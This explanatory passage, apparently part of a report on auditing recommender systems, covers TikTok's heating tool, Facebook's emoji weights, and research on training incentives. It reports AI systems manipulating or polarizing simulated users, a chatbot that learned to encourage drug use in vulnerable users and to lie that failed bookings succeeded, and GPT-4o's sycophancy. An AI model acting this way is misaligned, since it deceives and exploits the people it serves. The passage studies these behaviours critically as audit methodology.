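Some interventions do not appear in the ranking weights. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed that TikTok staff could push chosen videos into users' feeds by hand, which the company called "heating" internally. According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, an employee entered the number of views a video should get, and the system delivered them. Staff often used this to court influencers and brands.

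Internal documents put heated videos, which were made to go viral with a button, at 1 to 2 per cent of what people watched each day. TikTok replied that it heated only 0.002 per cent of videos, and that the aim was to give users more varied content (Fernandez, 2023, *The Secret “Heating” Button*). Both figures can be right if the first is a share of views and the second a share of videos. In that case, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

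No change to the ranking weights would remove a heated video from the feed, so ablating the weights would point the auditor towards some other cause. To find it, the auditor would need the heating tool's records, showing which employee heated which video, when and for how many views. *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret 'Heating' Button To Make Any Video Viral* (Leow, 2023) reports that staff also used the tool for personal interests, so the auditor should compare these records with the company's written policy on heating. Heating is clear evidence that somebody wanted people to see a particular video, but not that they wanted its effect on viewers. If an employee was only doing a friend a favour, the company may not have wanted either.

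### When components cover for each other

An auditor who tests one component at a time can wrongly rule out components that are responsible. Suppose two parts of the system each supply the teenager with videos about loneliness. One finds videos like those she has finished, and the other finds videos that similar users have finished. If the auditor turns off only one, the other still fills her feed with them. The auditor might conclude that neither part matters, although turning off both would solve the problem.

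*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases. The study rebuilt a recommender in which nine search methods, or "routes", each propose up to 200 films. In one version, a formula merges the nine lists and keeps the best 200 films, and a ranking model then picks the ten the user sees.

For one user, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th, so it missed the list. The researchers asked whether a route called SimpleX-I2I was responsible. The route had not proposed the film, and turning it off made no difference. They then turned off three other routes instead, and the film still missed the list. When they turned off SimpleX-I2I as well, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films, which took up places among the 200.

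The method turns this reasoning into a definition. A component is responsible for an outcome if there is a set of other components that the auditor can change without altering the outcome, and changing the component as well then reverses it. The set may be empty. Its smallest possible size determines the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other components in the smallest such set)

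A component that can reverse the outcome by itself has a degree of 1. SimpleX-I2I needed three others, so its degree was 1/4.

After each change, the auditor has to rerun every later stage that the change could affect. Turning off a route alters which films compete for the 200 places, so an auditor who kept the old merged list would be testing a system that could never have existed. The auditor and the company also have to agree beforehand on the disputed outcome, the components the auditor may change, and each component's alternative setting and owner. Li and colleagues call this agreement an accountability contract. They stress that the result does not establish intent or liability, but an investigator could at least use the list of owners to identify which teams to interview.

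Li and colleagues applied the method to 258,809 cases drawn from data on film ratings, beauty products and online shopping. Changing one component at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the links between components and the outcomes they were responsible for, and only 0.36 per cent in one setting. This strongly suggests that a component can be responsible for an outcome even when ablating it alone does not change that outcome. These results come from rebuilt systems, though, and components may overlap more or less in real platforms.

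The method also usually fails to explain why an item is missing from a user's list. In 90 to 98 per cent of such cases, no permitted combination of changes could bring the item back. The cause had to lie outside the tested components, perhaps in the ranking model, which Li and colleagues reran but did not audit. In the teenager's case, the ranking model would be one of the most likely causes.

Testing every combination also becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Nine components that are either on or off require 2⁹ = 512 reruns for each user, which is manageable, but twenty would require more than a million. An auditor of a real platform would have to test only a few suspected components, probably chosen with the help of the change log.

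A company could also object that a degree of 1/4 means little, because turning off SimpleX-I2I in the system that ran would not have helped *Mary Poppins*. That objection is fair if a regulator is deciding what to order the company to change. A more practical use of the same reruns is to find the smallest set of changes that would have removed the sad videos from the teenager's feed.

### Rules that outlast their removal

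A replay can also go wrong if a hand-set rule has changed what the model learned, because the rule's effect can continue after the rule is gone from the code. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this appears to have happened.

To discourage late-night viewing, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in the spring of 2022, it added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

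The campaign backfired. Users in the treated group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time on it overall. Only about 18 per cent of the treated group had received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the way people responded to the reminders. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more related entertainment. In support of this, they found that categories which had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most space in the feed. Viewing of live streams, which the bonus did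 not apply to, stayed the same, as did overall use among people who never opened the app at night.

This is good evidence that a tiny rule can have large and lasting effects, since the rule altered at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. The evidence that learning was responsible is less direct, because the researchers inferred this from what users saw and watched and did not test the model itself. They concede that the celebrities may have made people fonder of the platform in general. It is also odd that in the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations grew by 3.9 per cent and celebrity entertainment's by only 0.6 per cent. Perhaps users had got used to staying up later and were watching what people tend to watch at 3 a.m.

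An auditor inside the platform could test Luo and colleagues' explanation by training two copies of the model, one with the responses to the reminders and one without, and comparing the feeds they produce. If the copy trained without the responses recommended fewer games and less celebrity content to the same users, the explanation would be right.

An auditor who arrived a month after the campaign would have found no bonus in the code and, after running a replay, would have attributed the extra late-night viewing to learned behaviour. That finding would have been correct but incomplete, because a human decision had started the behaviour and only the change log would have recorded it. The decision would still have been poor evidence of motive, since the campaign's stated aim was the opposite of its result. A case against the platform would depend on what it did after seeing the figures.

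### What remains readable when most of the system is learned

In May 2026, X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". In machine learning, a hand-engineered feature is a model input that people designed, such as a count of how often a user has replied to an author. The statement does not cover the weights or the remaining rules of thumb.

The larger release of 13 August showed how much control people still have over the ranking. Antipov describes bonuses for new authors, penalties for negative reactions and measures against monotonous feeds. Mick's list for December includes a push for new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. An auditor can read all of these rules and switch them off in a replay, one at a time or together.

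In January, X withheld the weights "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported, and it gave no information about the model's training data. In August it published the weights, along with enough of the system for outsiders to run the ranker themselves, according to an X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Other platforms will now find it harder to argue that showing their weights to a regulator in confidence would be too dangerous.

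Publishing code does not prove that it is the code that runs the feed. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this. A regulator could check it itself by running a sample of real requests through the published version with the same data and comparing the results with what users saw. Any systematic difference, such as one account that always ranks higher in the real feed, would point to a rule or model that the company had not published.

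The learned part is harder to inspect. PPC Land, a trade publication, argues that X's design gives the company "plausible deniability" about posts with links, because the model could systematically demote them without any written rule. The auditor can test for this by giving the model the same post with and without a link and comparing the predictions. If the post with a link does worse, the auditor still has to find out why. Users may simply like such posts less, or an earlier rule against links may have shaped the data from which the model learned.

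The same approach works for the teenager's feed. The auditor gives the model two viewing histories that are identical except that one user lingered on videos about loneliness and the other skipped them. The model then predicts how long each user would spend on a new sad video. X's system suits this test because its model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a difference between the two predictions can only come from the histories. The auditor can multiply that difference by the weight on viewing time to work out how much the lingering would raise the video's score.

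A researcher quoted by Engadget warns that companies are moving decisions into neural networks that even their own engineers do not understand. Auditors can compare predictions without understanding the network, but they will find only the patterns they think to look for. For example, a model that passes every test about loneliness might still steer the same girl towards videos about extreme dieting.

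## Testing whether the training objective rewards manipulation

An auditor can work out which kinds of behaviour the training objective rewards and look for those first, since it is impossible to list every harmful pattern in advance. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time can improve its score by getting better at finding videos a teenager already likes, or by changing her into someone who watches more. If changing her increases viewing time, the system may learn to do it even if nobody at the company has thought of it.

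### The next view and the next month

Suppose the feed can show her either a comedy clip, which she will finish with a probability of 0.6, or a sad one, which she will finish with a probability of 0.5. The sad clip also lowers her mood, and in a low mood she finishes each of the next twenty videos with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6. The expected number of finished videos is:

comedy first: 0.6 + 20 × 0.6 = 12.6

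sad clip first: 0.5 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.5

A system that predicts only the next view will show the comedy. One that has learned to maximize total views will show the sad clip, which loses a tenth of a view now but gains two later. Engineers usually build the second kind with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time.

A next-view system can still take advantage of a low mood that she is already in, but it gains nothing from making it worse.

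*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that predicting brief engagement is common in the industry, and *RecoMind* (2025) warns that moving an existing system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Some platforms are optimizing over longer periods anyway. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest now uses rewards for long-term engagement and retention in several parts of its service and balances them against immediate engagement. An auditor who hears that a feed optimizes "engagement" should therefore ask over what period.

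### Drawing the path from recommendation to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check an objective for such incentives before looking at any output. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has a square for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, circles for everything else that matters, and arrows from causes to effects. For a feed that earns reward for a whole month of viewing, one of the paths would be:

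tonight's video → her mood tomorrow → what she watches tomorrow → reward

The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on her mood if influencing it is a means to more reward. Formally, for a decision d, a variable X and a reward U, the incentive exists if every best strategy satisfies

E[U with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

given what the system knows when it decides. To apply this, the auditor leaves tonight's video as it is but imagines that she wakes up in the mood a different video would have produced. If her expected viewing changes, her mood is a tool for gaining reward.

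Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. If the reward depends only on whether a user finishes tonight's video, no path runs through her mood tomorrow, so the system can have no incentive to change it. If there is a path, the incentive is possible, but the diagram does not show how strong it is. To draw the diagram, the auditor also has to know what causes what, and a company may well dispute that videos affect a user's mood at all.

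The same researchers suggest a redesign that rewards the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing her preferences. But a user who becomes interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests. The redesign still gives auditors a good comparison. If a version trained on real viewing time fills her feed with sad videos and a version trained on the predictions does not, the reward for influencing her mood is a likely cause.

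### When a short-sighted system learns to look ahead

A company might answer that its model predicts only the next view, so the path does not exist. An early experiment gives reason to doubt this defence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a tiny "unit test" in which a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

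| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

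Ordinary learners defected, as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the rewards, yet in large populations the learners often cooperated. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at each comparison, so the procedure copied them. In the researchers' terms, population-based training revealed an incentive that had been present but hidden.

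Cooperation also emerged without selection among a population. Q-learning, a common algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so it came to associate cooperating with the rewards that earlier cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, its predictions became accurate sooner, but its users' interests drifted faster and further. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training procedure increased it. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This largely worked in the unit tests but failed in the news simulation.

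Platform staff select in a similar way when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best retention. An auditor should therefore include launch decisions in the diagram. The auditor could also run the company's own training procedure on a small test like this one.

### Forecasting what a feed will do to its users

A company can also try to estimate a recommender's effect on users before launching it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences change. Staff can then use the model to simulate a new recommender and predict how users' preferences would shift.

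The researchers judged whether a shift in users' preferences was suspicious by comparing it with two baselines, the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They tested this method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how much the users valued the items they chose, according to their preferences at the time and according to each baseline.

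| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes the long run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender has the highest engagement (the first column), but judged by their original preferences, users would have got almost nothing from what it led them to choose. The next-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, but few companies would willingly give up that much.

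When the researchers had to estimate the shifts from logs, the unpenalized long-run system looked better than it was, scoring 1.28 against initial preferences instead of −0.08. The penalized system still ranked above it, so the method may be better for comparing two feeds than for measuring the harm of one. The researchers had also designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded.

### Polarizing first and profiting later

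A system may have an incentive to manipulate users without acting on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call manipulation "learnable" if the system has something to gain by changing the user. They say the system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect later preferences. An auditor can test for this in a simulator by retraining the system with the effect on users switched off and comparing the results.

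In their own simulation, a recommender suggested thirty articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent. This was a much simplified version of an effect that some studies have found on real social media.

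The system learned to handle left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which hardened the user's views. For the rest of the session, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, the articles they preferred. The same stages appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

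A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then recommending only the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training produced a manipulative strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the crude recommender also showed users a few opposing articles by chance, so some of its success may have come from polarizing them too. If a safer strategy performs nearly as well on a live platform, the company will find it hard to argue that it could not have reduced the harm.

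### Chatbots that learned whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots rather than recommenders in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them to act on those urges. The model had already been through safety training, but it was encouraging these users within a few rounds.

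The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as something set the two groups apart.

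Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An auditor would do better to compare the system's responses to pairs of users who differ only in a possible vulnerability, using cases close to those in the training data.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but could improve the model's benchmark scores. In another setting, a chatbot learned to lie to users, telling them that a failed booking had gone through. When a second model filtered such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest similarly warn in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025) that harms in recommenders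 can arise from well-meant attempts to reduce them.

A short horizon did not prevent manipulation in these conversations, which were only one or two turns long. The model only had to recognise users who were already vulnerable, not make them vulnerable.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a more recent study, found similar targeting when the model had access to users' traits, and compared this with training in which the traits were hidden. In theory, a model that cannot tell users apart learns what works for the average user, so it should become a little too agreeable with everyone. A feed has a long viewing history for each user, so targeting is the likelier danger for the teenager.

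### What simulated users can and cannot prove

These experiments prove that ordinary training methods can produce a system that exploits a weakness in users, if the weakness exists and exploiting it increases the reward. They leave open whether real teenagers have the weakness and whether a particular platform's system has learned to exploit it. Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which is plausible. The polarization and preference-shift results depend more on invented rules about how people change.

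Researchers now often use language models to play the users, and *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls simulation the main way to study long-term feedback when experiments on a live platform are not feasible. But the newer simulated users have problems of their own:

- A null result can come from the settings. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a recommender seemed to have no effect on activity while users could take only 12 actions. With a limit of 20, it clearly increased activity.
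- Traits can run together. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what the user engaged with, which distorted measures of satisfaction.
- Random assignment may not work as it does with people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study, and adjusts for characteristics such as the users' income and religion. The model may in effect be playing a different person in each condition.

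A simulation is therefore most useful for generating predictions that an auditor can check against the platform's records. For instance, if the feed has learned to lower users' moods to increase their later viewing, it should sometimes show sad videos early in a session or a bad week, even when the alternatives score better on immediate viewing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

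OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

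Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. It launched the model because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

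| Date in 2025 | Events, according to OpenAI | Finding, if the account is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Staff add the ratings signal, testers voice unease, and the company decides to launch | Emergent, with a warning that called for further checks |
| 24 to 26 April | The update reaches all users by the 25th, and staff monitor it | Emergent |
| 27 April | The problem becomes clear, and staff change the model's standing instructions that night | Known, but not tolerated |
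| 28 to 29 April | Staff restore the earlier version, which takes about a day | Known, but not tolerated |

Nothing in this account suggests that the harmful influence was designed. OpenAI wanted answers that users liked, which is different from wanting to fuel their anger.

The launch decision is the hardest to classify, but "emergent" fits better than "tolerated". OpenAI knew of the general risk that a model might flatter people, had heard its testers' doubts and could have waited, but these facts do not show that it knew this version was flattering people. The more natural criticism is that OpenAI should have looked into the testers' unease before launching. This finding depends almost entirely on the company's own description of what the testers said. If a tester had called the model a flatterer in even one note before 24 April, and that note had reached the people who approved the launch,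 the finding would change to "tolerated".

The cause is also not yet certain, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports that explanation by describing how flaws in human feedback can teach a model to put agreement before accuracy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models already flatter people before any feedback training. GPT-4o was more balanced before the update, so something in the update made it flatter users more. Retraining the model without the ratings signal would show whether that signal was responsible.

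### Whether the system itself can intend the effect

The GPT-4o findings concern what the company knew and wanted, not whether a system can have intentions of its own. Two sets of definitions make that second question at least partly testable.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts concepts of intent from criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims to bring it about. It also intends any step necessary to reach an intended result. It "obliquely" intends a side effect that it regards as almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money.

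A feed that predicts only the teenager's next view fails this test for her mood, because it doesn't predict how she will feel. A system with a longer horizon that models her future state might pass. Ashton accepts that a system can plan implicitly, when later rewards change its estimates of earlier choices, so engineers don't have to program the planning explicitly.

Ashton allows an auditor to infer an aim whenever another available action was foreseeably less likely to cause the result. This clause seems too permissive because, read literally, it would count almost every foreseen side effect as intended.

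Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a stricter test. A system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make the other action just as good for the system. Suppose a week of sad videos yields 100 minutes of viewing from the teenager and a week of football yields 70. The auditor then simulates a week of football in which her mood falls just as far as it would have with the sad videos:

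- If she now watches 100 minutes of football, the sad videos were useful only because they lowered her mood, and the system intended the low mood.
- If she still watches 70 minutes, her low mood was a side effect.
- If she watches 85 minutes, it may have been one of several reasons. Ward and colleagues refine their definition to cover such cases.

Nobody can guarantee a real girl's mood, so this works only in a simulation, which has all the weaknesses of simulated users. The auditor can also let the system adapt to the changed conditions and see whether it switches to football. This reveals the system's intentions reliably only if the system is very good at finding the best strategy and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

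The training objective alone doesn't show whether a recommender will manipulate its users. In an example from the same paper, a user prefers either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive. A recommender that always matches the user's taste gets exactly as much reward as one that always shows addictive content. Training could produce either, so an auditor has to test the system the company actually trained.

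The two approaches can disagree about known side effects. If a system predicts that a video will almost certainly deepen a teenager's low mood and shows it for other reasons, Ashton would call the effect obliquely intended, while Ward and colleagues would call it unintended. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition lets unacceptable outcomes pass as side effects. For most feeds, however, "almost certain" is a hard standard to meet, because harm to any one teenager may be unlikely even when harm to some of a million is nearly inevitable.

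A system's intent, under either definition, is not evidence of the company's intent. Staff may have chosen a long-run reward to improve retention without knowing that the system lowers users' moods to achieve it. A company can also design a harm using a simple next-view model that has no intentions about anyone's mood.

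## Reading internal documents for what the company knew and decided

An auditor who has shown that rewarding viewing time fills the teenager's feed with sad videos still has to find out what the company's staff knew and what they did about it. The best evidence is usually in documents the staff wrote before anyone was investigating. A large platform produces millions of these, and a search for damning phrases will nearly always find a few, so it is safer to trace a single effect through the documents in date order.

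### How to build a dated record

The auditor first describes the effect narrowly, for example "fifteen-year-olds who finish several sad videos in one evening get more of them the following week". Six questions then need answers, each with a date and a document or witness to support it:

1. When did someone first report the effect, and how sure were they?
2. Who received the report, and could any of them change the feed?
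3. Which remedies did staff test, and did they work?
4. What would each remedy have cost in engagement or revenue?
5. Who decided what to do?
6. What reason did they give at the time?

Suppose that in June an internal researcher reports the teenager's pattern from the earlier example to the team that runs the feed. In July engineers test a limit on sad videos for users under 18, which cuts exposure by 60 per cent and viewing time by 0.4 per cent. In September the feed's director rejects the limit at a launch review because it would make the team miss its viewing-time target. The effect was therefore tolerated from September at the latest, because somebody with the power to change the feed knew of it and rejected a remedy that worked.

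Small changes to this record would change the finding. If the researcher's manager never passed on her report, it is harder to argue that the company decided anything, although the law may still treat the company as having known about the effect. If the director refused the limit because it also hid videos in which other teenagers explained where they had found help, the company had a good reason, and the auditor should ask whether anyone looked for a better remedy. If the team saw in July that low moods lengthened sessions and raised the weight on viewing time for that reason, the effect became designed, although it began by accident.

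A remedy can also have little effect in practice. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, describes a penalty that lowered a post's score. Scores had no upper limit, so the penalty made little difference to the highest-scoring posts.

Some kinds of document are better evidence than others, and each has a typical weakness.

| Document | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
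| Launch review | Who decided, what they had been told, and why they decided as they did | Staff write it to win approval and may leave out doubts |
| Experiment result | The size of an effect, what a remedy would cost, and when the company could have known | It may not show who read it |
| Target | What managers wanted from their staff | Wanting more viewing is not the same as wanting the harm |
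| Research report | That staff suspected a harm, and how good their evidence was | Researchers rarely make the decision |
| Chat message | Candid reasons, and who knew informally | People joke, exaggerate and leave out context |

The strongest combination of documents is an experiment result attached to a launch review, because it shows that the person who made the decision had been given the result. A viewing-time target becomes evidence about the harm when someone cites it as a reason to reject a remedy.

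### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The documents are detailed enough to reconstruct much of the history of one set of ranking weights, with dates.

Facebook users can like a post or react to it with an emoji, such as "love", "sad" or "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that from 2017 the ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The theory was that posts with many reactions kept users more engaged.

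Later that year people were commenting, liking and resharing less, according to internal charts described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In December the company planned a new ranking measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and introduced it in January 2018. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment thirty, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. Multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected.

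Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the public that the change would bring people closer to friends and family, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. The charts suggest that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement. Both motives may have been genuine, and neither amounts to wanting people to be angry. Canal Meio notes that the formula treated all the emoji alike, whatever the context. This is some evidence that nobody had singled out anger, but it also meant that a violent image could gain from the angry reactions it drew.

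At least one employee warned in writing that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." The exchange appears in an extract reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*.

The table shows how the angry emoji's weight changed from there. Its third column gives the points for a post with 10 likes and 40 angry reactions. A post with 100 likes and no reactions would earn 100 points throughout. The real formula had more terms, so these scores only illustrate the effect of the weight.

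| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Points for the angry post | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 10 + 200 = 210 | An employee warns about controversial posts |
| 2018 | 4 | 10 + 160 = 170 | Facebook introduces MSI and makes a first cut, to four likes for every emoji |
| 2019 | 4 | 170 | Data scientists confirm a problem, and the company drops a proposed cut |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 10 + 60 = 70 | Facebook cuts the weight of all the emoji |
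| From September 2020 | 0 | 10 | Facebook stops counting anger and makes "love" and "sad" worth two likes |

The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that the weight was cut from five to four. That cut would have left the angry post well ahead of its rival, and only the cut to 1.5 would have reversed the order.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That year the company also considered a remedy, reducing the value of emoji reactions, but abandoned the proposal at the last moment. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the company did not try to distinguish between emotions.

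On this record, the spread of such content was emergent until 2019, although there had been a warning that deserved a follow-up. It was tolerated from when the proposal was dropped until the cut in 2020. The start of the tolerated period is slightly uncertain. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* seems to place the research in 2018, which could lengthen that period by up to a year, so an auditor would want the original report with its date and list of recipients. Nieman Lab (2021) also mentions a 2019 report from outside the company that the angry reaction dominated many pages after the MSI change.

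The final cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. This makes the delay look worse in hindsight, but an auditor has to judge the 2019 decision by what the people making it expected. If a test had already predicted no loss of engagement, the case for "tolerated" would be very strong. If nobody had tested the effect, the company could say it was being careful, though such a test would probably have taken only a few weeks.

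Facebook's spokesman replied that the company had tested several versions of MSI and done significant research before launch, and that its goal was to improve people's experience. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook wanted anger. It also gives the auditor a reason to request the records of those tests next, because the tests may have shown how well angry posts would perform.

A decision about another part of the formula is easier to classify. MSI also rewarded posts for the comments and reshares they were predicted to prompt further down a chain of sharing. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, staff found that removing this reward for political and health posts reduced misinformation, and in April 2020 they asked Zuckerberg about extending the change. An employee summarized his response in a note, writing that the company would not launch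 it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". From the note, an auditor can learn who made the decision and why, but would still want to check the employee's summary with others who attended. Facebook answered that any ranking system will promote some objectionable posts and that it had teams working to reduce them. In August 2021 it announced that it would give predicted comments and shares less weight for political content.

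### Amazon Prime and a deliberately chosen interface

Documents can support a finding of "designed" more directly when people created the harmful feature themselves. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership scheme, without their consent and had knowingly made it hard to cancel. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

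In its complaint, the FTC cited years of internal discussion at Amazon about people who had joined Prime by accident. It alleged that executives slowed or rejected clearer designs because these would have hurt Amazon's revenue. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled the rest of the case that month, shortly after the trial began, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said that it and its executives had always followed the law and worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

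Amazon's staff, not a model, wrote each page of the cancellation process, including its fifteen options, and they could compare each page with a shorter one. If the allegations are right, the process was designed. The accidental enrolments look closer to tolerated, since Amazon wanted members, knew that some had not meant to join and was slow to fix this. The case settled, so no jury decided either point.

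### What the documents about teenagers contain

The American lawsuits over harm to minors have produced the largest collection of platform documents so far. One of the most discussed is a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, which became public in a court filing in November 2025. Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the results.

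One Meta employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about the results to the conduct of the tobacco industry. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. It also says the filing relies on selected quotations, and that it has listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers for over a decade.

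The objection to the method is fair, because participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. But a flawed study of a serious harm is normally a reason to run a better one. Project Mercury gives an auditor good evidence of when Meta had a warning, but little evidence about ranking, because it compared using Facebook with not using it and did not test any change to the feed.

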